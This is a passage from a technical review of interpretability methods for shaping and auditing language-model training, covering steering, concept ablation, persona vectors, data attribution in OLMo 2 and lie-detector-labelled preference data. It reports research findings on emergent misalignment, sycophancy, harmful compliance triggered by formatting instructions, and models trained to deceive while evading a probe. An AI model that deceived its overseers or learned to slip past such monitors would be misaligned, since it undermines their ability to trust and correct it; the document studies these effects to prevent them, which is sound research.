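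Marks and Tegmark tested truth directions in Llama 2 models. To find where the models stored a statement's truth, they patched activations between prompts that differed in one word, such as "Chicago" or "Toronto" being in Canada. They located it in activations at the end of the statement. They then fitted probes to statements about cities and used the resulting directions to steer the models as they labelled statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE. An effect of 1 meant that steering made the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction reached 0.77 for shifting false statements towards TRUE and 0.90 for shifting true statements towards FALSE.

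### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked in Qwen3-8B for an internal estimate of whether the model's current approach will succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. To get the value axis, they took the first paragraph written after the player discovers the criterion and subtracted the average activation before the point where the text meets the criterion from the average activation after it. On 25 held-out criteria, this direction separated the text before that point from the text after it with an AUROC above 0.95.

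The axis also worked on competition maths problems. Activations along it just before the model judged its own answer separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. The score along the axis also dropped just before the model backtracked with a phrase such as "Wait".

Steering towards high value made Qwen more likely to call its partial solution correct and less likely to backtrack. In programming tasks, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. To check whether the direction just made the model say "yes" more often, Jiang and colleagues also asked it whether the solution was *incorrect*. Steering towards high value then produced fewer "yes" answers.

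They next trained 50 copies of the model with DPO to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest value of the listed options in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36% after. When they asked 20 of these models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the models also wrote fewer comments, as they had under steering. Training on one narrow preference can apparently raise a model's confidence in unrelated work. A trainer could use the axis to look for such side effects, but so far the steering evidence comes from one model with eight billion weights. The axis may also include features specific to the guessing game.

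### Why the best classifier may not steer best

Marks and Tegmark's probes had similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, but their directions differed greatly in how well they steered the model. In the 13-billion-weight model, the logistic regression direction fitted to cities had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for the difference of means. In the 70-billion-weight model, the gap nearly disappeared for this training set, with effects of 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means.

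When logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel an unrelated feature, as described in the first section, steering along that direction can change the feature. Suppose that truth moves an activation by (1, 0) and topic moves it by some multiple of (1, 1). The tilted direction w = (1, −1) gives any multiple of (1, 1) a score of 0. But adding w to an activation is the same as adding two units of truth, (2, 0), and subtracting one unit of topic, (1, 1), so it changes the topic too. The difference of means avoids this if topics are balanced between the true and false statements.

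A direction can also steer a different behaviour from the one the developer wants. For example, a model can become less flattering without becoming much more willing to disagree. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) steered a model away from sycophancy to try to make it challenge users when they needed it, but warranted pushback rose only from 16% to 20%. A direction fitted to constructive pushback raised it to 39%, but also raised unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%.

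### When a test misleads

If ablation changes nothing, the model may still use the property somewhere else. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in its earlier layers. The effect of ablation also depends on the task. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing the directions that encode phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

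The model may also use a different direction for the same concept. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as code with security flaws or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, computed a direction for this behaviour from the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In a model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction in a band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating a random direction, or the misalignment direction computed from a model trained on insecure code, had no such effect. A researcher who tried only the insecure-code direction might have concluded that the behaviour didn't depend on any misalignment direction.

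When an edit changes behaviour, the cause may be general damage to the model or a property correlated with the probed one. Marks and Tegmark fitted one probe to text unrelated to truth, labelled only by whether its last word was likely. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this probe's difference-of-means direction changed the truth labels almost as well as some of the truth directions, with effects of 0.70 and 0.54. This may be because likely statements in the Spanish test set were usually true. A random direction wouldn't have revealed this problem, so a researcher also needs to steer with directions for the most plausible alternative explanations.

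### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues turned ablation into a training method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), in 2025. As Drake and Eberstadt describe it, researchers first choose directions with interpretability methods. Examples are principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few learned features. The researchers ablate the chosen directions every time the model processes a training example, then remove the ablation before testing or using the model.

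The ablation also changes the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited activation, the gradient that reaches the original activation is g − (g·w)w. This has no component along w, so the loss doesn't push the activation along w at the edited layer, and the model has to fit the training data in some other way. With directions from principal component analysis, the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

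Two studies from 2026 applied the same kind of edit but chose the directions differently. Drake and Eberstadt ablated their single misalignment direction while fine-tuning the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ablated a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B while training it to give bad advice. To find them, Nadaf showed the original model the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious, and took the main directions in which the activations differed.

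| | Drake and Eberstadt, insecure code | Nadaf, bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.75% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned answers, concept ablated | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Misaligned answers, random directions ablated | 4.4% | 27.5% |
| Narrow trained behaviour | 8.0% insecure code, against 10.4% with random ablation | Fell from 90% to 0% |

The columns aren't comparable, because the studies used different questions and judges. Drake and Eberstadt's result comes from one training run per condition and Nadaf's from three. In both studies, ablating a random direction did almost nothing, so the choice of direction mattered.

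Nadaf's model also lost the behaviour it was trained to have, so the edit may have prevented it from learning to give bad advice at all. The measure somewhat overstates this loss because it scores the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as the broad one, so anything that makes all answers more aligned automatically lowers the measured narrow behaviour. A model fine-tuned on harmless data with the same ablation got a full score on its task, but Nadaf cautions that this isn't independent evidence either. It is therefore unclear how much else the edit stops a model from learning.

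When Nadaf ablated the same directions only after the misaligned model had finished training, misalignment fell by 36%, compared with 100% for ablation throughout training. A developer who tests a direction only on a finished model may therefore underestimate the effect of ablating it during training. Nadaf also tried removing the directions from the weight gradient instead of the activations, which made almost no difference: 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

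Drake and Eberstadt also tried inoculation prompting, which needs no access to activations. It adds text to each training prompt that makes the unwanted behaviour expected. Here, the text presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and insecure code fell from about 28% to 10% of the model's coherent code. For this dataset, a developer would have good reason to try this simpler method first.

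### Persona vectors and training data

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a written description of the trait. An automated process uses the description to produce answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between their average activations.

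The same vectors can be used to screen training data before any fine-tuning. For each training prompt, the developer compares the training answer with the answer the model would have written itself:

projection difference = average of (h_training − h_own)·v

h_training and h_own are the average activations over the training answer and the model's own answer, and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If v is (0.6, 0.8), a training answer at (4, 2) scores 4 and the model's own answer at (2, −1) scores 0.4, so this example contributes 3.6. A high average across the dataset predicts that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait, because it will pull the model towards answers that show the trait more than its own do. Subtracting the score of the model's own answer matters because some prompts bring out a trait whatever the training data contain.

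Drake and Eberstadt tried a different way to predict emergent misalignment. They measured how much the training loss changes when activations move slightly along the misalignment direction. Across four datasets, this sensitivity put the amount of misalignment in the right order:

| Training data | Sensitivity of the loss | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4 |
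| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7 |

Rating the datasets by how openly harmful they were gave the wrong order, since the sports advice was the most openly harmful. But with only four datasets, the sensitivity could have given the right order by chance. The sensitivity measurements also came from models already fine-tuned on each dataset, so this version can't replace a check made before training.

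### Steering towards a trait to learn less of it

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors during fine-tuning, in a method called preventative steering. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations throughout training and stops when training ends. This can leave the model with less of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning would.

A simple invented example shows why. Suppose the training answers show a trait at level 3. The model supplies level m, which starts at 0, and steering adds α. If the loss is (m + α − 3)², training moves m towards 3 − α. Without steering, the model ends at 3. With α = 2, it only has to supply the remaining 1, and it stays at 1 when the steering stops. With α = 3, the steering supplies the whole trait and the model learns none of it. With α = −2, which steers away from the trait, the model must reach 5 to compensate, and it stays there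 when the steering stops.

Drake and Eberstadt saw this reversal when they fine-tuned all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. Steering away from the misalignment direction during training raised misaligned answers from 24% to 50% on average over three training runs. With random directions of the same size, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%. They conclude that removing a direction isn't a universal remedy, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because they subtracted a fixed vector instead of ablating the direction. The model can learn to compensate for a fixed subtraction, while ablation gives the same result however the model changes its activations along that direction. Nadaf makes the same distinction and found that ablation did prevent misalignment from bad advice.

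In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models. They fine-tuned each model on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, and increased the steering strength from 0 to 3 across a series of runs. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trained trait from 4 to 34% to between 89 and 100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained at the greatest strength, and how often attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, succeeded against the models trained on hallucination data.

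| Model | Sycophancy left (%) | Hallucination left (%) | HarmBench attacks that succeeded, without → with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

Steering reduced the traits only partially, and on Llama it hardly affected hallucination. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series, and the answers stayed coherent. Chen and Arditi had recommended the method in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, partly because it preserves MMLU scores.

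The change in refusals was much larger than the change in hallucination. Tang and colleagues think the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering mostly counteracted this. That side effect was welcome, but the sycophancy vector's side effects were mixed. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack score on one safety test fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with unsafe prompts on another rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise. Still, a developer who checked only MMLU and the target trait would have missed even the largest changes.

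### When a good alternative exists

Some researchers object to any use of model internals in training, but ablation and preventative steering are arguably safer than penalising a probe's score. Both leave the ordinary loss in place, so training doesn't directly reward activations that evade the probe. Gradient descent also tends to find the solution that is easiest to reach. Chen and Arditi point out that a model trained on insecure code can learn just that narrow task or become worse more broadly. If the narrow solution fits the data about as well, the edit to the activations only has to make the broad one slightly harder to reach. If no acceptable alternative exists, the model can fit the data only by working around the edit, so the edit has to keep working while gradient descent optimises against it.

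Drake and Eberstadt's results on insecure code fit this argument. Before fine-tuning, moving the activations towards the misalignment direction lowered the loss on insecure code, so the direction offered a shortcut. It also lowered the loss on secure code by about 70% as much, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to insecure code. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which can change the model only in limited ways, produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for fine-tuning all the weights. After full fine-tuning, the direction had almost no effect on the loss. With more freedom, the model seems to have learned the narrow task directly. Full fine-tuning still isn't safe in general, since it produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time when the training data was bad medical advice.

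In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose 20 sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B and added a penalty to the loss whenever fine-tuning moved one of them in the direction associated with misalignment. Across six kinds of harmful training data, most of them bad advice, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Performance on the narrow task fell by 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. A model can therefore learn to give bad advice on one subject without becoming misaligned more broadly. Nadaf's results might suggest that bad advice has no such narrow solution, but the ablation probably also removed something the narrow task needed.

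Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose their features with steering tests. Each feature had to cause misalignment in the original model when they increased its effect, and reduce misalignment in a misaligned model when they reversed it. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most during fine-tuning, worked partially or not at all. This is good evidence that a causal test is worth running before using a direction in training. Their method also balanced preventing misalignment with learning the narrow task better than preventative steering did.

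The 93% figure, however, comes from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned even with strong penalties, though penalising additional features kept it lower. Their method penalises features through the loss, so this result may not apply to ablation or preventative steering, but it shows that a short run can make an intervention look more durable than it is.

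Later fine-tuning can also undo the benefit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering edits into models' weights and then fine-tuned the models. In some cases, the original behaviour largely returned, although fine-tuning had reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. Checking only whether the edit was still in place would have missed this, so developers need to retest the behaviour itself after each round of training.

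Drake and Eberstadt measured misalignment with eight questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models can pass such tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. For example, models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when asked to format their responses as Python strings. The study found this problem with inoculation prompting and with two ways of adding harmless data, although some forms of inoculation reduced it. It didn't test ablation or preventative steering, so anyone who measures a low rate of misalignment after either one should also test prompts that resemble the training data.

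## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to the training data that caused it

Developers must know about a trait in advance to ablate or steer it during fine-tuning, and they must describe it before they can use persona vectors to flag training data. Many faults appear only after training, when the model does something the previous checkpoint didn't. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced such a change back to the training examples most likely to have caused it. They then removed or relabelled those examples and retrained the model to test whether the examples were the cause.

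### Comparing a change in behaviour with a training pair

The method needs one checkpoint from just before DPO and one from just after. Suppose that they answer a prompt p differently, with the response r₀ before training and r₁ after it. Let ā(p, r) be the average residual stream activation at one layer over the tokens of response r. The behaviour vector is

v = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

A DPO example has its own prompt q, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. Its datapoint vector is

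u = ā(q, r⁺) − ā(q, r⁻)

The example's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

score = v·u / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

All four averages come from the checkpoint before DPO, which also processes the response it didn't write, so the vectors share one activation space. A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model in the direction it actually moved, and a score near −1 means it pushes the opposite way.

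In an invented example, a model used to refuse a request, and its average activation was (1, 2). It now complies, and its average activation is (4, 6). The behaviour vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Training pair | Preferred | Rejected | Datapoint vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance preferred over refusal | (6, 5) | (2, 2) | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| The same pair with its labels switched | (2, 2) | (6, 5) | (−4, −3) | −0.96 |
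| A long greeting preferred over a short one | (5, 1) | (1, 4) | (4, −3) | 0 |

The first score is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so a pair with the datapoint vector (0.4, 0.3) would also score 0.96, even though its two responses hardly differ.

The surest way to learn what an example did is to train again without it, but nobody can afford to repeat that for hundreds of thousands of examples. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients instead. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, worked out how activation scores relate to them. If the behaviour of interest is the activation a along a direction v on some test prompt, the influence of a training example with loss L is, apart from its sign,

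∇(v·a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

where both gradients are with respect to the model's weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Kowal and colleagues replace H with the identity matrix. They also ignore how the weights link the test prompt's activations to the training example's. What remains is the dot product of v with the gradient of the loss at the example's own activation. They approximate that gradient by the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer, which gives the projection difference used with persona vectors. Xiao and Aranguri's score has the rejected response in place of the model's own answer, and divides by the lengths.

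These are large simplifications, but they save a lot of time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simplest activation score and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. Kowal and colleagues used both methods to filter data that causes emergent misalignment. The activation scores did better than influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, and worse when it didn't, as with wrong answers to school maths problems.

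### What clustering found in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri applied their method to OLMo 2 7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes the model's checkpoints and training data. The DPO data contain 378,341 pairs of responses. For each prompt, Ai2 collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. Ai2 then used the highest-graded response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

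Without starting from a suspected fault, they took 350 random prompts from real conversations and 350 random DPO pairs, and scored every prompt against every pair using the concatenated activations from all layers. A clustering algorithm then reordered the table of scores to put prompts with similar scores next to each other, and did the same for pairs. A block of high scores links prompts on which the model changed in some way to pairs that push it that way. A person still has to read the examples in each block and work out what they have in common.

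One block reflected the model's use of bold text, which was about six times as frequent after DPO. Another reflected longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards. In the matching training pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Some of the prompts in this block combined a harmful request with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses to each of 120 such prompts and used GPT-5-mini to judge them. The model gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time after DPO and almost never before it. Without the formatting instruction, the rate stayed low even after DPO. With the instruction, the larger OLMo 2 32B complied with the harmful request 25% of the time. A safety test that only includes harmful requests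 without formatting instructions would miss this problem.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a later account of the same research, does not claim that clustering alone would identify the formatting trigger, since the block also contained ordinary harmful requests, though the same clusters recurred in other random samples. On OLMo 3 7B, clustering also found a group of role-play prompts on which the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after, but Xiao and Aranguri did not retrain that model.

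### Ranking the pairs

To rank all 378,341 pairs, they built a vector for the formatting fault alone. They had Grok 4.1 write 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that drew a harmful response only from the model after DPO, and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. They then averaged the behaviour vectors of these prompts at layer 20. Adding this average to the activations of the model before DPO raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on prompts with the instruction and had little effect on prompts without it. When they recomputed the vector using the trained model's activations for the new responses, steering raised the rate to only 19%.

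The top-ranked pairs mostly involved harmful or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions about tone or format. In one, the preferred response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the rejected response declined to write it. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse, such as one in which the preferred response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

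Xiao and Aranguri describe the top-ranked pairs as mislabelled. That description fits the clearly harmful requests, but developers could reasonably disagree about the mocking poem, and many would want the model to write the critique of the television programme. It is worth reading a sample of the ranked pairs before changing any labels.

### Retraining on the edited data

They compared their ranking with two others. One, LESS, ranks each pair by how closely its gradient matches the gradients of the 150 harmful examples. The other uses GPT-5-mini's ratings of how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. For each ranking, they either removed the top pairs or switched their labels, then repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% with the original data.

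| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradient | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Activation vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the activation vector cut harmful responses by 63%, and switching their labels instead cut harmful responses by 78%. Removal did not reduce accuracy on the GSM8K maths test, which went from 72.5% to 72.9%, but switching lowered it to 68.2%. Neither method substantially lowered scores for following instructions. Refusals of safe prompts on the XSTest benchmark rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after removal and 11.2% after switching, though the rate had been 14.4% before DPO.

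Removing the ranked pairs lowered the rate of the fault, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67%. This is convincing evidence that the ranked pairs helped cause the fault. Switching 30,000 random pairs, however, lowered the rate to 4.96% and cut the GSM8K score to 68.5%, almost as low as switching the ranked pairs did, probably because wrong labels weaken everything DPO teaches, including the fault. Switching the ranked pairs lowered the rate to 1.66%, so only the further drop from 4.96% can be attributed to the ranking.

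The evidence that activations give a better ranking than gradients is weaker. Gradients did better when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, and much better when they switched 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the ranking, while activation scores keep capturing what the examples mean. That would explain why the gradient method got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 removals. But the random removals, which should have made little difference, gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%. The paper's margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs. By these numbers, a developer who wants to discard as little data as possible would do better with gradients or the judge.

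Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the vector, which involved generating 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction, from both checkpoints. The judge had to score all 3.2 million of those responses, while the training set contains only about 757,000. The comparison with gradients is fair because that method used the same 150 examples as the vector, but the saving over the judge depends on already having examples of the fault.

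### Dropping whole source models

Xiao and Aranguri also looked at which of the 20 source models had written the preferred responses in the top 3,000 pairs. They dropped every pair that contained any response from the four most over-represented models. Their best result came from a variant of the ranking that scores each pair by its highest score against any of the 150 vectors, instead of its score against their average. With this variant, the four models were two InternLM 2.5 models, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B. Dropping the pairs with their responses reduced harmful responses to 1.17%, and GSM8K accuracy was 74.2%.

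This removed far more data than the other tests. The four models had written 92,622 of the preferred responses, about a quarter of the total, and the test also removed pairs in which they wrote only the rejected response. The four models chosen using the judge's ranking had 32,099 preferred responses between them, and dropping those reduced the rate to 3.03%. There was no comparison with four models chosen at random, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from choosing the right models and how much from removing more data. Still, the method is easy to try when a dataset records where each response came from.

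### Faults that filtering can't remove

Xiao and Aranguri tested retraining on one behaviour in one model family, partly because few developers publish the data and checkpoints it requires. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the method on another fault, in OLMo 3 7B. After DPO, the model abandoned correct answers under user pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%. Removing up to 60,000 top-ranked pairs made little difference.

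The cause seems to be the choice of source models. In almost half the data, the preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to pressure 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. The pairs contain no clear examples of giving in, but a model trained on them with DPO learns the differences between the two source models, apparently including this one. When Blank and colleagues trained on this part of the data with its labels reversed, the trained model's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Reversing the labels is not a remedy, however, because accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test was only 39.3%, compared with 57.7% with the original labels.

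Their behaviour vector used the trained model's activations for the new responses. That version steered less well in Xiao and Aranguri's tests, so it may have made the ranking worse. But a random sample of 75,000 of these pairs produced about as much sycophancy as the full DPO data. Because the signal was spread across so much of the data, a better ranking probably wouldn't have helped much.

Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with supervised fine-tuning in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They trained an OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and ranked the examples for seven behaviours, using probes, activation differences, gradients and a language-model judge. Removing the top 10% or 25% was mostly no better than removing random examples. The model still told users that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase. Training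 on coding problems alone also produced the behaviours, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of them as part of an assistant persona, which almost any chat data can bring out.

Refusal was the exception, because it didn't increase with coding data alone and filtering did reduce it. The methods also worked when Rosser and Lee mixed harmless conversations with an equal number of examples of risky financial advice. Removing half the data at random lowered misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%, while removing half according to a probe's ranking lowered them to 2.7%, and using the judge's ranking lowered them to zero. The OLMo 2 fault is a favourable case for data attribution because it concerns refusal and a recognisable group of examples caused it.

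A developer can also look for such examples before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared sparse autoencoder features in the preferred and rejected responses of OLMo 3's preference data. They found pairs that teach compliance with unsafe requests, and DPO on these data made four models with 7 to 70 billion weights less likely to refuse harmful requests. They also found faults that developers would be unlikely to test for, and Ai2 describes one cluster of fan-fiction prompts in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. The earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger cluster of such stories.

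A strong match in activations doesn't prove that an example caused a behaviour, so retraining is needed to check. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated features that produce emergent misalignment when used to steer a model. Many of the top documents were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did, with up to 10.8% of answers misaligned.

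### When the model writes its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, unlike in DPO, an answer from early in training can affect all the later ones. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tests of whether gradient-based attribution works in this setting. BehaviorTrace doesn't test activation scores, but some of the problems it found could mislead any attribution method.

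Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. A short round of supervised fine-tuning taught the model to associate the nonsense word "frobnitz" in a prompt with "QZXBT" in the answer. Nautiyal then trained the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200, about half the answers could earn a bonus reward for containing "QZXBT". In an earlier and very similar experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers had weakened the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random answers had no effect. A good attribution method should therefore pick out the answers that earned the bonus.

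Across three training runs, the methods picked out rewarded answers more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well. It matched or beat the best method in two of the runs. This is because a group of answers contributes nothing to a GRPO update if they all earn the same reward. The bonus creates differences within groups, so steps with a bonus tend to have larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but not the answers that taught it the behaviour. They couldn't have done much better in this test, because all the answers in a step shared one gradient.

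Nautiyal then generated new answers with the model from step 100 and computed a separate gradient for each. By that point, 82 to 93% of the answers contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual for the model. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which measures how likely the model is to produce them, identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. The table shows the AUROC for telling apart answers to the same prompt after correcting for this effect.

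| Training run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| Second | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| Third | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Only gradient size seemed to matter in the first run, and only direction in the second. Even with the same model from the second run, a new set of answers lowered the AUROC for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is close to guessing. Nautiyal therefore recommends repeating such tests over several training runs and several sets of answers, and comparing the results with rankings based on gradient size alone and on log-probability.

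In all three runs, however, the gradient from the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed partly in the same direction as a target gradient for the behaviour (cosine similarity 0.11 to 0.30). This worked only when the target came from places where the model itself had written the word, not from an artificial answer that began with it. In a whole answer, the other tokens obscure this signal. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) also found that removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole examples for stopping a model from picking up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better in reinforcement learning too, but a planted nonsense word is much easier to locate than a behaviour like sycophancy, which can be spread over a whole answer.

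## Using a probe to label preference data

Xiao and Aranguri looked for bad preference pairs after DPO had trained a fault into the model. A probe can also help to label the pairs before training, which is most useful when ordinary labellers can't recognise the fault. For example, people who rate a chatbot's answers may prefer a confident lie to an awkward truth, and a model trained on their ratings then learns to lie. Having experts check every answer would cost too much, so the developer can buy a few thousand expert labels, fit a probe to them, and use the probe to choose which of the remaining answers the experts see.

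*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested how using a probe to label preference data affects a model's honesty. The paper calls this procedure SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). A lie that the probe misses still earns the highest reward, so training could produce either an honest model or a more skilful liar.

### The dataset and the probe

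Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples written by large language models. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive answer denies it.

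Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the examples for the probe, using 2,925 to fit it and 325 to choose its threshold. They kept another 5% for the final test and used the remaining 58,500 for preference learning. The probe is a logistic regression on the last token's activation in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.993, although catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. They varied the threshold to see how the probe's true positive rate affected the models trained on its labels.

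### From rewards to preference labels

No real labellers took part. Cundy and Gleave gave each answer a reward that stands for how much the labellers would like it: 2 for a lie the probe misses, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie the probe flags and an expert then reviews. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

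For an undetected lie, this is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. For a detected lie, it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹) = 0.37 / 3.09, or 12%.

The paper prints 5% for the second case, which is probably a mistake. A probability of 5% would need a reward of about −2, but the calculations in the paper's appendix also use −1. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from FAR.AI, the research organisation where both of the paper's authors work, reports that the truth beat a detected lie 88% of the time, which agrees with the formula.

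If the probe catches a share t of the lies, the label favours the lie in 0.12t + 0.73(1 − t) of the pairs. With t = 0.57, that is 38%, so even a fairly weak probe produces labels that mostly favour the truth. The average reward for lying is 2 − 3t, which is below the truth's reward of 1 when t exceeds one third. Above that point, a model gets more reward on average from lying than from telling the truth only if it has learned which lies the probe misses.

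### How honest the trained models were

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers to get a reference model. They then either ran DPO on the labelled pairs, or used the pairs to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and ran GRPO with its scores and a KL penalty. They used the probe only for labelling, unlike methods that use a probe's score as a reward during training. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers to new prompts were deceptive.

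The table shows three of the resulting models. The third column comes from the formula above.

| Training method | Probe's true positive rate | Pairs whose label favours the lie | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |

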